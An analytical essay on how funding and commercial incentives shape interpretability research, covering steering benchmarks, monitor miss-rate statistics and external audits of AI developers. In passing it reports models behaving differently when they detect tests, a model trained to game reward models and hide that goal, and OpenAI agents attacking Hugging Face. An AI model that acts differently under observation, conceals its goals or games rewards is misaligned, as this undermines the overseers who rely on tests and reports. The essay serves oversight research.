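NDIF is free to use. It runs on computers at a national supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and its eleven outside advisers all work at universities or academic computing centres. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models up to Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Researchers can also request other models, including checkpoints, which are copies that a developer saved during training. This makes it much easier for a university to study how a model changes as it learns, provided the developer has released the checkpoints.

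NDIF therefore makes large models much cheaper for university groups to study, but the groups still depend largely on companies to provide the models. Llama came from Meta, and NDIF's other language models include ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. NDIF also doesn't let a university study a closed model before its release, as Anthropic's own researchers can.

Bau Lab, the group behind NDIF, points out that researchers can use NNsight to change how a remote model runs without having a copy of it. A developer could in principle offer this kind of access to a closed model while keeping the parameters private. It would still have to agree to let outsiders see the activations, and public funding can't secure that agreement. The funding is also fairly small. NDIF's whole grant is only slightly larger than Goodfire's first funding round, and Goodfire's total funding is about 23 times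 the size of the grant.

### Similar research under two names

How university researchers label their work can matter to them almost as much as which model they study. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to study the internals of language models in similar ways while barely aware of each other.

The older group worked in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. By 2016 its members were analysing what neural networks had learned about grammar. They trained probes, examined individual neurons and mapped how models distributed attention across words. Many struggled to find an audience at first. Their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, met in 2018 and quickly became popular, and in 2020 the field's leading conference gave interpretability its own track. These venues made interpretability a safer subject for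 students who needed publications.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in computer vision. The most common way to explain an image classifier was to highlight the pixels that had influenced its answer, but researchers increasingly doubted that this worked. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his study of circuits from those methods. His group turned to language models in 2021, after several members had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. By then, NLP researchers had been using similar methods on language models for about five years.

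A new community grew up around the work at Anthropic. Many of its members came from outside NLP and worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because they thought it would help people build more dangerous AI. When their papers started to appear at conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of earlier work, including better baselines.

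This lack of contact probably wasted a good deal of effort. By 2019 NLP researchers had found that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, so a high score proved little by itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe find the same problem in newer work with probes and SAEs, where researchers again have to argue for testing whether a feature causes the behaviour. They might not have had to repeat this argument if the two groups had attended the same conferences.

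By 2024 people were using "mechanistic" in four ways. The strictest meaning covered only research that finds causes inside a network, and a looser one covered any study of its internals. Others used the word for anything that came out of the newer community, or for interpretability in general. This became confusing. In his popular guide to the field, for example, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with introducing the technique.

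Many NLP researchers eventually adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this partly by incentives, since students were excited about the field and funders were looking for people to support. Relabelling research doesn't necessarily change it, and NLP researchers kept some distinctive interests, such as using linguistics to analyse models. But some evidence suggests that Anthropic influenced what people studied. After it published promising results with SAEs in 2023, researchers in universities and elsewhere wrote a flurry of follow-up papers. NLP researchers had been working on closely related methods since at least 2018 without prompting a similar response.

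Anthropic could influence those papers without paying for them. Its name gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) publicity, and some students may have hoped that working on them would lead to a job there. Groups may also have chosen SAEs for scientific reasons, because Anthropic had shown that they could find recognisable concepts in language models at a time when far more people cared about language models. The commercial and scientific reasons probably both contributed.

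The two communities have since moved closer together. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this convergence. Most of its 27 authors, who include Saphra, work at universities, but six, including Barez, are affiliated with the AI company Martian, and another has posts at both MIT and Anthropic. It is often hard to say whether a paper like this comes from academia or industry.

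### Grants for questions without customers

Grants can support questions that no customer would pay to answer. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money where it will do the most good, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. They name the Long-Term Future Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving. These funders worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so they have a reason to pay for research on deceptive models even if nobody can sell the results.

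Grants also affect which questions researchers choose, though. A researcher who depends on these charities has an incentive to present a project as safety research, just as a start-up has an incentive to present it as useful to customers. The funding could also disappear quickly. Many safety researchers doubt that mechanistic interpretability will reduce catastrophic risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some generous support may end if those doubts spread, but they expect many researchers to continue anyway out of curiosity.

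The NSF's grant to NDIF pays for shared equipment and training, and lets users choose their own experiments. This protects unfashionable questions better than a grant for a particular topic does. But users still have to find money for salaries, and the funder that pays a student's salary may have more influence over the project than the one that provides the equipment.

### Industry's pull on AI research

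The best measurements of industry's influence cover AI research as a whole rather than interpretability specifically, but they are still useful because interpretability researchers face the same pressures on people, equipment and reputation.

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

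Ahmed and his co-authors argue that universities can't simply do the basic research and leave the applications to companies, because in AI the same models often serve both purposes. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most language models, as basic research in 2017, and companies were using it in products almost immediately. The argument is particularly strong for interpretability, because the models that researchers want to understand are often commercial products.

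Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether companies study a smaller range of AI topics. They sorted AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into topics based on the words in their abstracts, then measured how evenly the papers covered the topics and how different the topics were from one another. On most of their measures, diversity rose quickly after 2012 and levelled off around 2017. Random samples of 1,000 papers involving companies were less diverse on every measure than samples of other papers. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, product recommendations and faster hardware, while universities did more on medicine, law and ethics.

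The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft. These universities collaborate a lot with companies and may have adopted some of their priorities. Or they may all have concentrated on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because it was producing the best results. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, allowing for how much each published. In most versions of that analysis, the difference between companies and other organisations was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Klinger and colleagues present the study as descriptive and don't claim that companies caused the narrowing. Medicine has better evidence on this kind of question, from comparisons of company-sponsored and independent drug trials.

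Company-funded papers seem to get more attention from other researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those that named no funder. A young researcher might sensibly conclude that working with a company gets a paper noticed, although companies may also choose to fund people who were already successful.

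Gnewuch and Ruas also argue that company-funded research is insular because it cites other company-funded work about two percentage points more often than average, but by the same measure, publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own groups even more. The share of papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Both shares are much lower than Ahmed's 38%, mainly because company employees can write papers without acknowledging a grant.

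A more recent comparison, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers papers on generative AI, including language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. It divides credit for each paper according to how many authors each institution had. Six leading US universities produced 3,578 papers and five companies produced 1,527, but the companies' papers received more citations in total, averaging 78 each against 22 for the universities' papers. Public research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons.

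Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives lead companies to neglect problems that appear once people are using a product, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation. Only 4% of company papers dealt with the high-risk areas they searched for. The figure for universities was just 6%, even though they don't have the same reason to avoid embarrassing findings. Lack of data is probably a large part of the explanation, because companies rarely let outsiders see how people use their models.

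Their figures for hallucinations and other factual or coding errors don't fit the claim of neglect very well either. Companies produced 24 papers in this category and universities 28, but the category's share of company research was about twice its share of university research. These are small numbers from a keyword search, but the pattern makes commercial sense, because customers notice when a model invents facts.

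*Whose Safety?* (2026) comes closest to measuring interpretability itself. It reports that research on interpretability and understanding models fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while the combined share for robustness, defences, limits on capabilities and the study of threats rose from 18% to 60%. *Whose Safety?* connects the shift to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers new dangers to study and companies new products to protect, so the shift fits both a scientific and a commercial explanation. Because the field was growing, the number of interpretability papers may well have risen even as their share fell.

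### Potts and the 2025 meeting

Companies can also influence academic research by holding meetings about its future. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years" for university and industry researchers, and invited participants to write short papers for it. Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, posted a draft of his paper online beforehand.

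In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the field's critics. Some think that large neural networks are too complicated for anyone to explain usefully. Potts replies that people built these systems and can examine every part of them, which should make them easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on explaining those. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because researchers might measure everything in a model and still find that any accurate explanation is too long for a person to use. Potts accepts that current methods may prove inadequate.

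Other critics see AI as a branch of engineering that can progress without theories. Potts compares this to telling structural engineers that they don't need models of wind. He also argues that interpretability has already improved AI. In 2013, researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build a better one. Later, the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of new kinds of language model. These are components that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. On LessWrong, plex had treated a similar design as a warning that interpretability research could speed up AI. Potts's case is strongest if interpretability includes any careful study of how a model works, but some critics would say much of this is ordinary engineering.

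Potts finds it harder to answer the criticism that interpretability hasn't made AI safer. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as he knew, nobody had used a circuit or a feature to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, he would rely mainly on people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the longer term. Anthropic's 2026 system cards have since given interpretability a larger role in safety assessments, though still alongside behavioural tests.

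Potts advises the field to do deeper theoretical work, analyse things people care about, produce more improvements to models and "diversify away from AI safety". He recognises that favouring methods with a clear route to better models could narrow the field, but still thinks doing so is a good bet.

Some of this advice suits Goodfire, which sells ways to improve models. It suits Anthropic less well, because Amodei's main public argument for interpretability is that it will make AI safe. Potts's own reasons are that he wants to face less scepticism and recruit more of his colleagues. He has also criticised Goodfire's essay on neurons. He was therefore probably not just telling his hosts what they wanted to hear.

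The hosts' influence was probably less direct. They chose the meeting's subject and guests, which gave them some say over which questions the field's leading researchers discussed together. A university could have organised the same event, and the BlackboxNLP workshops had brought researchers together since 2018, but a university can't offer those researchers' students jobs at Goodfire or Anthropic.

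## Why demonstrations favour steering over verification

Companies also influence research through public demonstrations, which reach investors, students and customers who may never read the papers behind them. Steering is much easier to demonstrate than verification. A researcher can show that steering can change a model's behaviour with a few outputs that the model would obviously not have written otherwise. To show that a detector rarely misses anything, a researcher needs many trials and a reliable way to recognise the misses.

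Demonstrations would favour steering over verification even if nobody made money from interpretability, because a single example can prove that something is possible but not that it is rare. This difference matters more when funders judge research by what they can see.

### How many trials a check needs

If a monitor misses a fraction p of harmful requests and the trials are independent, the chance that it catches all n requests in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. A perfect score on 300 trials is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%.

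All of these trials need harmful requests, which are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 300 of them from ordinary traffic means correctly labelling about 300,000 requests. Testers can write the harmful requests themselves, but then the result may not apply to attackers who adapt to the monitor.

False alarms are also a problem, as with Reflection AI's probe. A detector can look excellent in a demonstration with equal numbers of good and bad cases, but raise so many false alarms in practice that it is exhausting to use. If it catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, about 99% of its alarms are correct in the balanced test. If only one case in 1,000 is bad, only about 9% of its alarms are correct, with 95 real alarms and 999 false ones in every 100,000 cases.

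Steering can fail too. It may work on only some prompts or make the rest of the answer worse. But people who have just watched it work have less reason to ask how often it fails.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steering demonstration came from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues), which Anthropic published in May 2024. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, although roughly 65% of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. One feature responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

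The researchers steered with a feature by replacing its value f with a chosen value α. They left the other features unchanged and added back the part of the activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The result is h′ = h + (α − f)d, where h is the original list of activations and d is the feature's direction. For the bridge feature, they set α to ten times its highest normal value.

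Later that week, Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It would probably describe the bridge if asked what it imagined it looked like. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate". In his post *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), he called the model "absurdly fun and weird".

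Anthropic wanted people to see what its interpretability work could do. It described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" and stressed that it had not given the model new instructions or retrained it. The demonstration was important because changing a feature and watching the output change shows that the feature affects what the model writes, while reading the texts that activate it shows only a correlation.

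The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration didn't establish that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature well in normal use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, points out that the text that typically activates this feature is unrelated to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own rating system. The label fits only when the feature is very active, and the demonstration pushed it far beyond that level. The post compares this to calling water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that weak activations affect a model's predictions less than strong ones, but agreed that they still matter.

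The post also questions whether the method finds important features consistently. Its author looked for 22 safety-related features from the smallest autoencoder in Anthropic's published list for the largest, and only seven seemed to reappear. A commenter noted that the list was probably incomplete, so the true number could be higher. Templeton and colleagues had warned that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computations. Users could not have discovered these problems by chatting with the steered model.

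Anthropic measured steering more carefully in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later. The researchers varied the strength of 29 features related to social bias and politics, then tested the model's biases and general knowledge. Moderate steering had little effect on the knowledge scores, but stronger steering reduced them sharply and sometimes made the model unusable.

The side effects of steering were hard to predict. Turning up a feature active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Two features associated with neutrality and multiple perspectives did reduce bias in all nine categories of one test. In a limited comparison, prompting was about as precise as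 steering.

Anthropic did this check and published the mixed results despite commercial pressure. But bias scores for 29 features are much less exciting than a chatbot that claims to be a bridge. Nanda credited the chatbot with impressing investors.

Golden Gate Claude probably didn't inspire Goodfire, whose founders were already interested in applied work before the demonstration. But Goodfire's product Ember worked in much the same way, so the demonstration may well have made Ember easier to explain to investors. This is an impression rather than a measured effect.

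### Goodfire's demonstrations

Goodfire's public demonstrations, such as Bissell's investigation of the leaked email address and the tool for painting images with a model's features, also produced results that people could judge immediately.

The image tool needs much less verification than a safety monitor because a person looks at every picture and can discard the bad ones. A feature that sometimes produces the wrong object is only a nuisance. But nobody checks every query that passes through a privacy filter. A few impressive examples are therefore reasonable evidence for a creative tool, but very weak evidence for a system that has to work unattended.

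### What AxBench measured

In January 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues, a group based mainly at Stanford, tested steering on a much larger scale in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Google DeepMind's free sparse autoencoders and tested two layers in each of two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The benchmark tests detecting a concept and steering towards it separately. For most methods, the researchers supplied 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. The detection test used new passages, including difficult ones that contained a related word in a different sense.

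The steering test measured how well each method could make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths on ten requests per concept, using five to pick the best strength and the other five to report results. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any of the three is zero, so an answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the request scores zero.

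| Method | Detection (AUROC, maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the group's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
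| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the request. This scored more than five times as high as steering with sparse autoencoders. "Difference in means" also beat the autoencoders on both tests. This very simple method subtracts the average activations for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it.

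The researchers also tested detection with the concept in only about 1% of passages, which is closer to real use. The ranking changed little and the autoencoders still did poorly, but two other methods that had been weak in the balanced test got substantially worse.

AxBench may have been somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. The concepts came from automatically written labels, which often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. If a label is wrong, turning up the feature can't produce the concept the judge scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels explain at least part of the low scores. The benchmark also gives autoencoders no credit for discovering unexpected concepts.

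A company selling steering would have had little reason to pay for this comparison. Charitable grants from Open Philanthropy supported part of the work. The researchers had a different incentive to favour steering, because they were introducing their own steering method. It did well among the methods that work on activations, but they reported that prompting beat it.

### How later results changed the ranking

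Several groups set out to improve the steering scores. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. They turned up each feature on a neutral prompt and measured whether this made the words associated with that feature more likely. Keeping only features that did well on this test raised the average steering score in one layer of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546. The method doesn't help with concepts for which no feature passes the test.

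Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. With the new labels, steering with sparse autoencoders performed about as well as LoRA on several topics, though still worse than prompting. They note that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions.

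Other researchers did beat prompting on AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained interventions to make answers containing the concept more likely, which considerably narrowed the gap with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) at Nokia Bell Labs, in *Steer Like the LLM*, designed steering to imitate prompting. They found that an instruction changed a model's activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same change to every token.

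Their method therefore adds αλ(h)v to the activations, where v is a direction, α is the overall strength and λ(h) is a learned function that sets how strongly to steer each token. They trained the best version, which steers at every layer, to reproduce the changes that prompting makes. It scored 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting, and 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

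In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and measured the side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and other abilities. In one comparison on the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered the relevance score by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the relevance score by 0.11. When the researchers averaged eleven kinds of side effect, no activation-steering method expressed concepts better than prompting without also doing more damage.

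Steering also has trouble with longer tasks. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steered models could decide when to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline a request. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored slightly higher than prompting on first decisions (42.0% against 40.5%). It then succeeded in only 16.25% of follow-ups, compared with 24.5% for prompting, so a demonstration that ended after the first decision would have wrongly favoured the steering method.

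By October 2026, some steering methods had overtaken prompting on the original benchmark but not on broader tests. Most of this evidence comes from small models. On AxBench, prompting worked much better in the 9B model than in the 2B one, so it may be harder to beat in the large models that companies sell.

Steering does have one clear advantage over instructions, which is that it can still work when users talk a model out of following them. Wu, Yu and colleagues' steering method could suppress a concept even under attacks that defeated prompting. A customer worried about jailbreaks could reasonably choose it despite its lower average score.

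Commercial incentives aren't needed to explain the effort that went into these methods. Universities did much of the work, and AxBench gave researchers a score to improve. Simple detectors already scored about 0.94 out of 1, while the best steering score was less than half the maximum, so steering offered more room for a publishable gain. A detector that scores well on 500 artificial concepts may still miss dangerous behaviour in practice, but researchers would need a harder test to show that.

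### Why a good detector can steer badly

The computer scientists Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas have pointed out that the best direction for predicting a property may not be the best one for controlling it. Funding that improves steering therefore won't necessarily give auditors better detectors.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two activations, x = s + n and y = n, where s is the property of interest and n is unrelated noise. The best predictor of s is x − y, because subtracting y removes the noise. But steering along that direction raises x and lowers y, while a real increase in s would leave y unchanged. The right way to steer is to raise x alone, even though x is a worse predictor because it contains the noise.

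The difference in means picks out x in this example, because the average of y is the same whether or not the property is present. A probe can use y to cancel the noise. This may help explain why the two methods detected concepts almost equally well on AxBench, but the difference in means scored 0.239 at steering and the probe only 0.098. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

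Arad and colleagues found that few features scored highly both for responding to the input and for affecting the output. Many features in a model's early layers respond to particular words in the input but have little direct effect on the output. Features in later layers are more likely to affect what the model writes. One early feature responded to the word "primary", and turning it up too far made the model repeat the word "school". A later feature associated with hair, turned up to the right strength, made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

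*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most closely correlated with a behaviour were not the best for steering it. But the gap isn't inevitable. When Jørgensen and Hansen chose features only by how well they matched human tags, the features still steered surprisingly well. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering, was good at detection and better at steering than the other simple activation methods in their comparison.

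A customer who pays for a better way to control a model may therefore also get a useful detector, but only if somebody tests the method as a detector. *Detection Without Correction* showed that a good detector also needs a separate test of how well it controls a model.

### When steering helps verification

Steering can be part of a check, so it does not always compete with verification. The clearest example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model scored 0% for misbehaviour in some of the company's safety tests. Nanda explains in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this looked wonderful until the researchers realised that Sonnet often detected it was being tested.

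Researchers compared a model's activations on prompts that suggested a test with those on prompts that suggested a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran, to make the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8%. Nanda emphasises how simple the method was, and says that attempts at nearly complete reverse-engineering had contributed nothing to it.

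This result also shows a weakness in the 3/n formula, which holds only if the test cases resemble real use. If a model recognises every test and behaves well because of it, even 30,000 clean trials provide very little evidence of how it will behave with real users. Steering helped here, whereas more trials could not have. Prompting might also have failed, since telling a model that it isn't being tested could make it more suspicious.

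Subtracting a direction can have side effects, as the later benchmarks confirm, so some of the misbehaviour could have come from the disruption itself. The 8% figure is therefore not a direct estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in use. Researchers can check for this effect by steering with unrelated directions of the same strength. If those cause much less misbehaviour, reduced awareness of the test becomes a better explanation. Even so, the original 0% was clearly not safe to rely on, and Anthropic learned this from a result that made its own product look worse.

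Steering can also test an explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and doubt its usefulness in products. But they think it is valuable in research, because if steering a feature produces the expected topic, the feature's label is more likely to be right. Golden Gate Claude provided this kind of evidence for one feature at one extreme setting. To verify the label, researchers would also need to test weaker settings and count the failures.

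### Auditing games

An auditing game measures verification more directly. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to find it. The organisers know the goal, so they can score each investigation as a success or a failure. Outside such games, researchers usually have to check an explanation without knowing the right answer.

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to seek high ratings from the systems that score answers during training, even when those systems had mistaken preferences. The model also learned to hide this goal when asked. Three of the four investigating teams found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its activations or training data.

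The game has some of the appeal of a steering demonstration because it ends with a clear, easily described result. It also rewards a team for finding something its employer might not want to hear. Verification can therefore be shown to an audience, but somebody has to build the test first, which takes much more work than amplifying a feature.

Three successes in four independent trials would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 99% for the success rate. The real uncertainty is greater, because all four teams investigated the same model. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the game tested more than their interpretability tools. A goal that researchers planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

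A stronger version of these games would use many models with different hidden goals, along with some ordinary models, so that the organisers could count both false alarms and misses. As with a monitor, ruling out a miss rate above 1% would require auditors to investigate about 300 models with planted goals and find the goal in every one.

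## Who pays for verification

An auditing game with 300 models would need a sponsor with plenty of money and no stake in the result, and few organisations fit that description. An AI developer is the obvious customer because it controls access to the model and can fix what the audit finds, but it suffers if the auditor publishes a serious fault. Users and the wider public would benefit most from hearing about the fault, but they have no practical way to pay for the audit.

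A rough calculation shows why a developer might pay for a private check but avoid a public one. Suppose a check costs c and has a probability q of finding a serious fault. Finding the fault early saves the developer F, but publishing it costs L in lost business and trouble with regulators. Publishing a clean result earns T in trust. The private check is then worth qF − c to the developer, and the public one q(F − L) + (1 − q)T − c. With invented figures of q = 20%, c = $2 million, F = $20 million, L = $50 million and T = $5 million, the developer gains $2 million from the private check and loses $4 million on the public one. The public check might save everyone else far more than $4 million, but the developer would receive none of it.

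Developers sometimes want an independent examiner because people trust a clean result only if they believe the examiner would have published a bad one. A developer that expects to pass may therefore accept strict terms, while one that expects a bad result will prefer a private check or none.

Charities fill part of the gap. In a December update, Apollo Research (2024) reported partnerships with the UK government's AI institute and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was still looking for charitable funders who would make recurring seven-figure commitments, and its leaders were spending a lot of time fundraising. Goodfire had closed its $7 million seed round by then.

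### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 allow an unusually direct comparison between an interpretability vendor and three research organisations, which all agreed to examine OpenAI's models at about the same time. The agreements followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The attack probably raised the value of a clean report.

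OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that independent groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they tested for scheming and cyberattacks, among other risks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

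Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators more access. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures could happen while only the company's own staff are using a model. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone.

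OpenAI chose Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms. Apollo Research describes its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Goodfire | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
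| Question | What is going wrong inside models during training, and how can researchers fix it? | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards notice? | What misbehaviour arose in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests missed? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Access | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
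| Duration | Continuing collaboration | Four months, six people | A first phase covering one run | Six weeks |
| Main readers | OpenAI's researchers | The public | The public | The public |
| Publication | Findings as the work progresses | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

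Apollo has the most clearly testable assignment. It will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the evaluator tries to confirm or refute specific safety claims made by the developer. A developer that has already written down what the evaluator should check can't easily treat a vague reassurance as a pass.

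METR's assignment comes closest to requiring a miss rate. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors, following an earlier one.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. The public could read a favourable report on released models while Transluce knew of a problem in an unreleased one. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would know about such a problem. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in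 early 2027, although the details are unsettled.

OpenAI defines only one of the four assignments, Goodfire's, as an analysis of model internals. The three organisations writing mainly for the public will work mostly from models' behaviour, written reasoning and training records. Their access to checkpoints may allow some study of activations, but that isn't the stated purpose. Goodfire's assessment therefore depends most on interpretability, and its main readers work for OpenAI.

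There may be a scientific reason for this, since models still reveal a lot in their written reasoning and a public assessor could sensibly start with behaviour. But Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues in one summary that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to model internals, because models can recognise tests. In its first year, Apollo Research (2024) published three interpretability papers and began exploring tests for deception that look inside the model. Interest in using internals for public verification clearly existed before OpenAI drew up these assignments.

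### Assessment or contract work

Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

The description fits even if no money changes hands. The assignment uses Goodfire's product for its ordinary purpose at one of the world's largest AI developers. If it goes well, OpenAI may become a customer, and other companies will have seen OpenAI trust the product.

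The reply is that this kind of work improves safety directly. If Goodfire finds that a model is learning to cheat, OpenAI's researchers can change the training within days. Readers of a public report can't retrain the model, and by the time they see the report, the company may have moved on to its next model. Mowshowitz himself is happy that OpenAI is getting extra help with interpretability, whatever people call the arrangement.

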